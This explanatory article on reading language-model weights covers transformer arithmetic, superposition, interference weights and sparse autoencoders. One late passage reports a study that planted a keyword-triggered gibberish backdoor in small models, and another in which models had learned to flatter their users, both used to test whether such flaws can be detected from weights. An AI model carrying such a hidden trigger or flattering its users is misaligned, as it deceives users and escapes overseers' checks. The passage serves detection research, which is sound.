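# Can the weights of large language models be read directly, and what do deployed systems add to the opacity?

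## What are a model's weights, and what happens when the model runs?

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Chat assistants and coding agents write their answers by running such a function repeatedly, one fragment at a time. The function consists mostly of multiplication and addition, and the numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which are then stored in a file and don't change. The largest models have trillions of them. Anyone with the file can print any weight to its last digit. The file has none of the names and comments that programmers leave in source code, because no programmer wrote the numbers.

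Most people use a deployed system rather than the weights themselves. The system consists of the model and the software that assembles its input, runs its tools and passes on its output. It helps to understand the model first, and the easiest way is to follow one sentence through it.

### From text to probabilities

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. People who study how transformers work internally mostly use the vocabulary of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The example sentence comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a small open model, Pythia-1b, would continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are".

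A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, the pieces that make up the model's vocabulary. Each word in this example is one token, so there are five, but a rare word usually becomes several tokens. The model then looks up each token in a large table of weights, called the embedding, and gets a list of numbers, or vector, with 2,048 entries in Pythia-1b.

This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is just the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers. (Some new designs bend this picture. In Kimi K3, a large Chinese model from 2026, each layer can choose which earlier layers to draw on instead of taking the plain sum, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how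 a giant frontier AI model works*.)

Pythia-1b has 16 layers, and each has an attention part and an MLP part.

Attention moves information from one token to another. Each attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight of them per layer in Pythia-1b. Take a single head at the token "cabinet". It scores "cabinet" against each token up to that point, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to take a weighted average of what it reads from those tokens' streams. Then it adds the result to the stream of "cabinet". In symbols, with $x_j$ for the stream at token $j$, the output of the head at token $i$ is

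$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

$A_{ij}$ is the share that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are weights. $W_V$ determines what the head reads, and $W_O$ determines how it writes the result. If the head gives "key" a share of 0.8, most of what arrives at "cabinet" is information about "key". Elhage and colleagues stress that which token the head reads from is separate from what it reads there. Two other weight matrices produce the shares and play no part in the copying.

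The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) part processes each token's stream separately, moving nothing between tokens. It passes each stream through a set of neurons, 8,192 per layer in Pythia-1b. That is four times the width of the stream, a typical ratio.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final token by one more table of weights, the unembedding. Out comes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A last formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

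$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If "is" scores 2 points higher than "are", it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

### One neuron, worked through

A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer, and its output is a single number. It computes a weighted sum of the stream, adds a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function $\varphi$:

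$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Suppose the stream had only three entries instead of 2,048. Let the neuron's input weights be $w = (0.8, -0.5, 1.2)$ and its constant, or bias, be $b = -0.3$. Let $\varphi$ be the ReLU, the simplest common choice, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

For a token whose stream is $(1.0, 0.4, 0.5)$, the sum is $0.8 - 0.2 + 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.9$, so the neuron outputs 0.9. For a token whose stream is $(0.2, 1.0, 0.1)$, the sum is $0.16 - 0.5 + 0.12 - 0.3 = -0.52$, so it outputs 0.

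The neuron also has output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream. Suppose they are $(0, 2, -1)$. On the first token, the neuron multiplies them by 0.9 and adds $(0, 1.8, -0.9)$ to the stream, which becomes $(1.0, 2.2, -0.4)$. On the second token, it adds nothing, so nothing later in the model can depend on its output for that token.

Real models tend to use smoother functions than the ReLU, such as the GELU. The GELU would give about 0.73 and −0.16 in the two cases, so a neuron that looks "off" may still contribute a little. Having a nonlinearity matters more than its exact shape, because without one, a stack of MLP layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

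### What stays fixed and what changes

In the example, the weights ($w$, $b$ and the output weights) were the same for both tokens, but the stream and the neuron's output differed. Values that a model computes while it processes a particular input are called activations. The streams, the neuron outputs, the logits and the attention shares are all activations. (Engineers often call the shares $A_{ij}$ "attention weights", but they are activations because the model computes them afresh for every text.) Once the model has finished, the software can discard the activations. A conversation does not change the weights unless the developer later trains the model on it.

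A model is a deterministic function $p = f(x; \theta)$ that computes the output probabilities $p$ from the input tokens $x$ and all the weights $\theta$. The software then samples, drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. Sampling causes most of the variation users see when they ask the same question twice.

Commercial services can give different answers to the same question even when the software always takes the most probable token. The main cause is variation in server load, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round the results of their additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and the order can depend on how many users' requests the server is handling in one batch. Running the same batch again gives identical results, but a user cannot see which other requests are in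 it. On a busy server, the probabilities can therefore vary very slightly, although mathematically the weights and input determine them exactly.

### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights are random numbers and so is the text the model produces. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Run the model on a piece of text and note the probability $p$ that it gave to each token that really came next.
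2. Compute the loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over those tokens, which is large when the model gave the right token little chance.
3. Use calculus to find, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much.
4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

In its simplest form, the last step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Large developers use more elaborate versions of this rule. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that the loop ran through 15.5 trillion tokens in pre-training. Post-training then adjusted the same weights further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well at tasks.

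People choose a model's architecture, data, loss and rewards, but not its weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Subject-verb agreement is an example. Yao and colleagues tested copies of Pythia-1b saved throughout its training. Up to step 512, the model favored singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000 of 143,000, it got 99.0% of the test pairs right, where a pair counts only if the model handles both the singular and the plural sentence. Nobody had given it the grammatical rule, but following the rule lowered the loss on ordinary text, and the small training steps found some setting of the weights that implemented it. By the end of training, the score had fallen to 94.8%. The remaining errors came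 from sentences where the second noun had the opposite number to the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets", which people also get wrong.

### Features, circuits and ablation

To describe what a model does with "The key to the cabinet", researchers need units larger than a single weight and smaller than the whole model. They often use three terms for these units.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as whether the subject of the cabinet sentence is singular or plural. Features often take the form of a direction in the space of activations, so that a stream lies further along the direction when the property is present. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that the subject's number passes through a one-dimensional channel of one attention head, which is an unusually clean case. Many features are harder to isolate, partly because a model can store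 more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For agreement, the circuit must register the subject's number at "key", carry it to "cabinet", where the model makes its prediction, and then raise the score of the matching verb. Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head do most of this in the finished Pythia-1b, which has 131,072 neurons and 128 heads. Early in training, two other heads carried the number, and the model later switched to the current head while its behaviour hardly changed. The same behaviour can therefore depend on different parts at different times, and testing the model's outputs would not reveal the switch.

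Ablation means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. One could set the part's activations to zero, but zero may be a value that the rest of the model never normally meets, and the damage would then be hard to interpret. Yao and colleagues used mean ablation, in which the part's activations take their average value over many sentences, so that the part still outputs something ordinary but no longer responds to the sentence at hand. They measured the effect on the agreement gap $G$, the average of $\ln(p_{\text{right verb}}/p_{\text{wrong verb}})$. In the finished Pythia-1b the gap was 3.48, which makes the right verb roughly thirty times as probable as the wrong one on a typical sentence. The necessity of a part is the fraction of the gap that disappears with it:

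$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G}$$

If ablating a group of neurons cut the gap from 3.48 to 0.87, that group's necessity would be 75%. The researchers also tested sufficiency by running the singular sentence with the group's activations from the plural one and measuring how far the model's verb prediction shifted toward the plural.

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, using units like these. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a mechanism if they can use their knowledge of it to predict what the model will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal, such as controlling the model more precisely.

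### How many weights there are

Researchers do much of their detailed work on models far smaller than the ones people use. For *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model with about 67 million parameters. The vocabulary has 50,277 tokens and the stream is 768 wide, so the embedding table has 38.6 million parameters. Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 by 768 and two MLP matrices of 768 by 3,072, which makes about 7.1 million weights a layer and 28 million for all four. After training, the model's loss was 2.71. Guessing evenly over the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8, so training raised the typical probability of the right token from one in fifty thousand to about one in fifteen.

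Kimi K3, a successor to Kimi K2 whose weights are also open, is at the other end of the range. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 42,000 times as many.

| | Bushnaq and colleagues' research model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 93 |
| Numbers per token in the stream | 768 | 7,168 |
| Vocabulary | 50,277 tokens | about 160,000 tokens |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
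| Weights in total | about 67 million | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights in use for one token | all | 104 billion |

The last row reflects a design called mixture of experts. In all but one of Kimi K3's layers, 896 smaller networks, the experts, replace a single large MLP, and a routing step selects 16 of them for each token. So the model uses under 4% of its weights to process any given token, and which ones it uses depends on the text.

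Models of this size are no longer rare outside the companies that build them. On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of a model with one trillion parameters, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. A week later Moonshot released the weights of its newer flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At two bytes per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 5.6 terabytes.

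## Why can't the weights be read the way source code can?

Anyone with a few terabytes of free disk space can download Kimi K3's weights, but looking at them reveals almost nothing about what the model will do. Size is only part of the reason, since programmers routinely find their way around the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of source code.

### Names and purposes

A programmer who wanted software to choose the verb after "The key to the cabinet" might write this:

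```
if subject.is_plural:
    verb = "are"
else:
    verb = "is"
```

The processor doesn't need the names `subject` and `is_plural`. The programmer chose them to help other people understand the code, and split the program into files and functions and wrote comments for the same reason. Someone who still doesn't understand the purpose of a line can read the design document or ask the line's author.

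Pythia-1b contains a version of the same rule, which Yao and colleagues traced to 18 neurons and one attention head. Those neurons alone have about 74,000 weights, and nothing in the file distinguishes them from the other neurons' weights. The file does have labels, such as each matrix's layer number, but they describe the architecture, in which no layer is assigned a task such as handling verbs. The labels were the same before training, when the weights were random.

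With weights, it is unclear which numbers belong together as one variable. This is a bigger obstacle than missing names, since a patient reader can often work out what an unnamed variable holds.

### The choice of axes

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and one part of a model writes a signal to it that a later part reads. The earlier part's output weights are $(1, 0)$, so it adds $(1, 0)$ to the stream. The later part's input weights are $(1, 0)$, so it receives $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$. Anyone who inspected these weights would conclude that the first entry carries the signal.

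Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees. Each becomes roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$, and the reader receives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, exactly as before. All four weights have changed, and the signal now seems to be spread evenly over two entries, yet the model does the same thing. This works for any writer $w$, any reader $r$ and any rotation $R$, because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing:

$$(Rr)^\top (Rw) = r^\top R^\top R\, w = r^\top w$$

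*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) applied the same random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of a model with 200 million parameters. The loss was 3.02 before the rotation and hardly changed afterward. Starting the training from different random weights changed it much more.

Their model used a simplified form of normalisation, and the usual forms restrict this freedom. A normalisation layer rescales a token's stream before the next part reads it. The most common kind in current models, RMSNorm, divides each entry by the typical size of all the entries and then multiplies it by a learned gain $\gamma_i$:

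$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

A rotation does not change a vector's length, so it leaves the denominator alone, but unequal gains restrict which rotations are possible. If the first entry has a gain of 2 and the second a gain of 1, the two axes are no longer interchangeable. Sweeney (2026) proved in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that when the gains differ, one can still reorder the entries and flip the sign of any of them, but not rotate freely. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, also subtracts the average of the entries, which leaves only reordering and flipping all the signs at once. Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven transformers, and no output score moved by more than about 0.0001. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, where LayerNorm does not permit it, changed the scores by more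 than 100.

Even this restricted freedom means that entry numbers don't correspond between models. Entry 17 in one file can be minus entry 203 in another while the two models compute the same function. The restriction applies only to the weights as stored, because an engineer can multiply the gains into the neighbouring matrices, after which RMSNorm models can be rotated freely again. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends this method to LayerNorm by folding the subtraction into those matrices too.

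Training seems to settle on a different set of axes each time. McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that separately trained transformers, the largest of them Pythia-70m, compute the same function in coordinates that differ by what looks like a random rotation. One matrix, fitted on a single batch of activations, translates between two such models. By contrast, Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base model kept 96% or more of their entries in place. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which Alibaba trained separately, no entry-by-entry match for the whole stream held up.

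In practice, the stored axes do differ somewhat from other directions. In a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 entries sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if every direction were equivalent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed this to Adam, the optimiser used in training, which scales each weight's step separately and so affects the stored axes differently from other directions. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports their explanation, reporting that the extreme values almost disappeared when Adam was altered to do this scaling in rotated coordinates. An entry may therefore stand out in the file because of the optimiser and not because of anything it represents.

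Neurons are a more promising place to look, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Take two neurons whose sums are $(1, -1)$. The ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get about $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The results differ, so rotating the neurons changes the model. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It is the reason to hope that single neurons mean something, but it does not guarantee that they do.

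### Three features in two dimensions

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing. Others are polysemantic and respond to several things that seem unrelated, such as cars and cats. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons of the first kind seemed to be rare in large language models, and explained this by proposing that features overlap in superposition. This became the standard account, though by late 2026 some researchers were arguing that it was wrong.

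The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Give each feature a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The model stores the active features by adding their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and sums the products. A single active feature gives 1 when read along its own direction and −1/2 along either of the other two. A ReLU then sets the negative results to zero.

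| Active features | Stored vector | Readouts for 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | $(1/2, \sqrt3/2)$ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $(0, 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when three are active, their directions cancel and it recovers none of them.

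Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and ignore feature 3. Suppose that each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that an active feature always has the value 1. Ignoring feature 3 costs a squared error of 1 whenever it occurs, so $p$ on average. The triangle costs 1/2 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which averages out at

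$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12 + p^3 \cdot 3 = \tfrac32 p^2 + \tfrac32 p^3$$

When each feature is active 1% of the time, the triangle's error is 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for the alternative, or about 66 times smaller. The two errors are equal when each feature is active about 46% of the time, and at 50% the triangle is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5. Most things a text might be about are absent from most texts, so most features in a language model are rarely active.

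Elhage, Hume and colleagues found arrangements like the triangle by training small networks. Each network compressed a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and rebuilt it as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the features' directions. When the features were always present, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the others. When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, it kept them all, in a regular pentagon. A network without the ReLU never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. The researchers said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks. Overlap typically shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Two random directions in a stream with 2,048 entries typically overlap by about 0.02, compared with 0.5 in the triangle, so there is room for many more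 features than dimensions, each slightly disturbing the rest.

### What overlap does to the weights

Suppose that someone has solved the problem of finding the directions and knows exactly what $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ stand for. They could then throw away the original coordinates and write down how strongly each feature acts on each other feature. Such feature-to-feature connections are called virtual weights, and for the triangle they are

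$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network just has to copy each feature, and the 1s on the diagonal do that. The −1/2 is there only because three directions had to fit into a plane, but a reader who took the table at face value would conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 2, perhaps for a good reason.

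Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections interference weights. They trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The weights that did the copying were large in both networks, while the accidental ones were unrelated between the two. Ignoring small weights was enough to remove the accidental ones, so they built a different toy network that had to compute something less trivial than a copy. There, the sizes of the real and accidental weights overlapped.

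A more reliable test is to remove a virtual weight and see whether the model's loss gets worse. But with $n$ features there are about $n^2$ virtual weights to test. Olah and colleagues were already training dictionaries of tens of millions of features, which means at least a hundred trillion pairs, and they worried that they would eventually need billions of features. Interference may be the main obstacle to explaining a model as a whole rather than one answer at a time, though they presented their note as preliminary work.

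Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) gave the first demonstration in a real language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their one-layer transformer has 2.9 million parameters and can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight running directly from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other contributions usually outweigh this weight, so it has little effect, but when it does affect the prediction, it makes it worse. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so the example doesn't depend on having identified features correctly.

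The researchers rewrote the whole one-layer model as virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million numbers into about 331 million. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. But roughly half of a random sample of the virtual weights helped the model on average, so tens of millions would be left to interpret. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would give a shorter description, but nobody has found one yet.

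### Activations and scale

The file also leaves out the activations that reach each weight. The neuron in the earlier example had the same output weights for both tokens but added to the stream on only one of them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares weights to the line `y = x + 5`, which is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. He argues that a weight connects one activation to another, so it makes sense only once both activations do.

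Turner, Wu and Batson, for example, found a feature in their model that is active mainly on line breaks in computer code. It depends mostly on attention to nearby code, together with negative weights that keep it from responding to other kinds of blank space. Yet its largest positive incoming weights come from token positions, which suggests that it tracks position in the text. Those weights have little net effect because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Both large sets of weights are real, but a reader can learn almost nothing from them without adding up their effects on actual text.

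Size makes all of this worse. At one weight per second, reading Kimi K3 would take nearly 90,000 years. Testing the model on every input isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens allows about $10^{52}$ inputs of just ten tokens. Olah takes this as the reason to study the weights, which are a finite description of the model's behaviour on every input, just as a program's code is.

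### The comparison with a compiled program

A model's weights are a mass of numbers, as is a compiled program. A compiler turns source code into binary instructions for the processor and discards the names and comments. Specialists still work out what the resulting files do, for instance when they analyse a virus. Olah compared the two in detail, matching the weights to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory while it runs. In both cases the analyst has to decide which stretches of memory belong together as a variable, and then what each variable means.

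The comparison to compiled binaries is fair about missing names and about size, since even binaries as large as operating systems can eventually be analyzed. It also gives a reason not to expect a short explanation of a neural network. No one expects to explain an operating system in one paragraph, and Olah expects neural networks to be at least as hard.

An ordinary compiled binary comes from source code that people wrote using variables and functions, and a decompiler tries to recover something close to that source. For a neural network, Olah said in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the goal turns directly into parameters and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". There may therefore be no tidy program to recover from the weights.

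Someone analyzing a binary can also look up what every instruction does in the processor maker's manual, and most bytes in memory hold one thing. A neural network's arithmetic is just as well documented and much simpler, but no manual lists which direction in the residual stream stands for "plural" or "this is Python code". Separately trained models use different axes, so a manual for one would not fit the next without translation.

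An experiment from November 2026 shows how much the missing source matters. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, can write the weights of a small network directly, without training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Alan Turing Institute examined a network that Astra had written to play the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. They gave the weights back to Astra and also to Claude Opus 5.5, and forbade both models to run the network. Both turned it into a short Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations they tested. The strategy was to work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there.

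That network was a compiled program, because Astra had planned the strategy before setting the weights. A network that learns the game by trial and error uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small. When Goworek and colleagues showed Astra networks they had trained on three games of their own, it recovered the layout of the board every time but mostly missed the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but it answered that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player also has to hit them.

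### Hidden, unreadable or unexplainable

People who call language models black boxes may mean that outsiders can't get the weights, that nobody can understand them by looking at them, or that nobody could ever explain them. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot.

Secrecy has little to do with why weights are hard to understand. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, while Moonshot and Mistral publish theirs. Anthropic's researchers can open any of Claude's weights, but they still chose a one-layer model for their study of interference.

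Weights are largely unreadable by eye, except at the input and output ends of a network, where the axes have known meanings. In the game networks, each weight in the first layer belongs to a particular square of the board and a particular kind of object. In a plot of the sizes of those weights, a person can spot the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man. Goworek and colleagues think that Astra's success at naming games depends mostly on this layer.

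Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same pattern with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters, whose weights he gave to Claude Opus 5.5 as plain text. The model did well at local arithmetic. For example, it found that the output weights of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, split the ten classes into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes in their usual order and got every name wrong. It also mistook a classifier of satellite images for one of animal photos. These were mostly single runs, but they suggest that a correct guess about a network can come from familiarity with popular datasets rather than from understanding the weights.

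Language models are harder to read than either. Goworek and colleagues planted a flaw that made small language models, with 190 million parameters, produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra, reading the weights as text and unable to run code, picked out the flawed model from a pair in 10 out of 10 attempts when the flaw had been present throughout training. When the flaw had been added afterwards, it succeeded in 7 out of 10, which could easily be chance. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that in the MIT study that started this line of work, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two models had learned to flatter its users. With a tool that showed attention patterns, it was right for all three pairs.

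None of this shows that weights are unexplainable in principle. A model's output follows exactly from its weights and its input, and researchers have already explained some pieces, such as the agreement rule in Pythia-1b. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades most people in the field assumed weights could not be explained. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* identifies a flaw in the pessimistic argument, which concludes that nobody can understand such weights because nobody can write them by hand. Astra's Breakout network has since shown that even the premise is false for small networks.

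A more serious doubt, raised in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, is that many of a model's features could match nothing that people have a word for, even if the model stores them as directions, as the theory of superposition holds. A complete explanation would then exist but be of limited use to us. Only further work on real models can settle how common such features are.

Researchers who study neural networks have complete access to them, which neuroscientists don't have to brains. They can record every neuron on millions of inputs without noise, and the neurons stay the same from one day to the next, as Olah notes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. They also have every connection and its strength, whereas mapping a brain's connections is a huge undertaking that still leaves out their strengths. A thought experiment in *the case for radical optimism about interpretability*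 illustrates the advantage. Few people would expect AI researchers to get far if they worked like neuroscientists, unable to copy or rerun a model and limited to ten electrodes, each too large to pick out a single circuit.

Researchers with complete access to a model can run any experiment on it, but there are too many to run them all. Even in their one-layer model, it was impractical for Turner and colleagues to test whether each of the 331 million virtual weights helped or harmed, so they tested 7,765 and estimated the rest.

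## What can be learned by reading activations instead of weights?

A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the activations it connects represent, so most interpretability researchers start with the activations. Activations are also practical to study because researchers can choose which texts to run the model on and compare the results. For example, a researcher can run Pythia-1b on a few hundred sentences with singular subjects and a few hundred with plural ones, record the residual stream at the same point in each, and subtract one group's average from the other's. This gives a direction that roughly separates singular from plural, without requiring the researcher to look at any weights.

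A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot x + b$. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples so that the sum is positive when a property is present and negative when it is absent. Probes take little compute and are often very accurate, but they only find properties that someone thought to label. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and nobody would have prepared labels for that because nobody expected it.

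### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to get the list of properties from activations. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions drawn from a very large set. A method that looks for such sums across many millions of vectors might recover that set.

An SAE is a second network, separate from the language model, that trains on the activations from one place in the model, such as the stream after layer 20. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

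$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and $f_i$ is the amount of direction $i$ that goes into the rebuilt vector. Researchers usually call these directions features, though they may not match anything the model uses.

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of nonzero entries in } f)$$

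The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct $x$ exactly by giving every coordinate of the stream two features, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, but these features would only restate the coordinates. The penalty grows with the number of active features, so a larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Many earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the feature activations instead of the number of active features.

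Even an SAE with the right dictionary can lose information when features overlap. Suppose an SAE uses exactly the three directions of the triangle example in both its encoder and its decoder, with no biases. It reconstructs any single active feature perfectly. But when two features are active with strength 1, the encoder assigns each a strength of 0.5, so the reconstructed vector is half as long as it should be and the squared error is 0.25.

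*Towards Monosemanticity*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2023, popularized the method by extracting many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The dictionaries have since become very large. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained SAEs with 131,000 features on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 entries. Each of these SAEs describes only one layer but has over 900 million weights, about a tenth as many as the whole model.

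### Putting labels on features

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but have no names, so they are labelled after training, now mostly by language models. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the usual procedure. They show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active, along with passages from each lower level of activity and some on which it is inactive, and ask what kind of text activates it. Then they give the model new passages without the activation values and ask it to estimate those values from the description. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the estimated and true rankings.

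Averaging these scores over a whole dictionary can mislead. An SAE could get an excellent average if most of its features each responded to one particular pair of tokens, which is trivial to label, while a few unlabelled features did all the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore weight each score by how often the feature is active.

The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), averaged over many tokens, is proportional to the sum of the features' frequencies, so it penalizes one feature active on half of all tokens as much as fifty features each active on 1%. SAEs do develop such high-frequency features, many of which seem to have no meaning. Adding a penalty on the squared frequency removed most of them and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

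A label based on the passages that activate a feature also leaves out what the feature does once it is active. The encoder weights determine when a feature is active, the decoder weights determine what it adds to the stream, and the two can concern different things. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, propose reading both the encoder and the decoder, and including the feature's effects after later layers have processed its output.

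### Tracing one answer

An SAE describes the residual stream at one point but not how the model computes the next point from it. To follow a computation, researchers use a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, also through a small number of active features. The transcoder can then stand in for the MLP.

Once every MLP has a transcoder, the step from one feature to a later one becomes easy to calculate. If feature $s$ writes the direction $d_s$ to the stream and feature $t$ in a later layer reads along $e_t$, then on the same token $s$ contributes

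$$f_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

to $t$. The product in brackets is a virtual weight, but here the activation $f_s$ multiplies it. On any one prompt most features are at zero, so most of the accidental connections drop out.

An attribution graph is the network of these contributions for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output, and its arrows carry the contributions. Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025, using transcoders whose features can write to all later layers. To keep the arithmetic linear, the graph fixes the attention shares and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, so it can't explain why a head gave one token a larger share than another. Because transcoders are imperfect, the graph also includes an error term for each layer and token, equal to the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's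 prediction. These terms make the totals correct, but they have no label and no incoming arrows, so the graph can't explain the part of the answer that runs through them.

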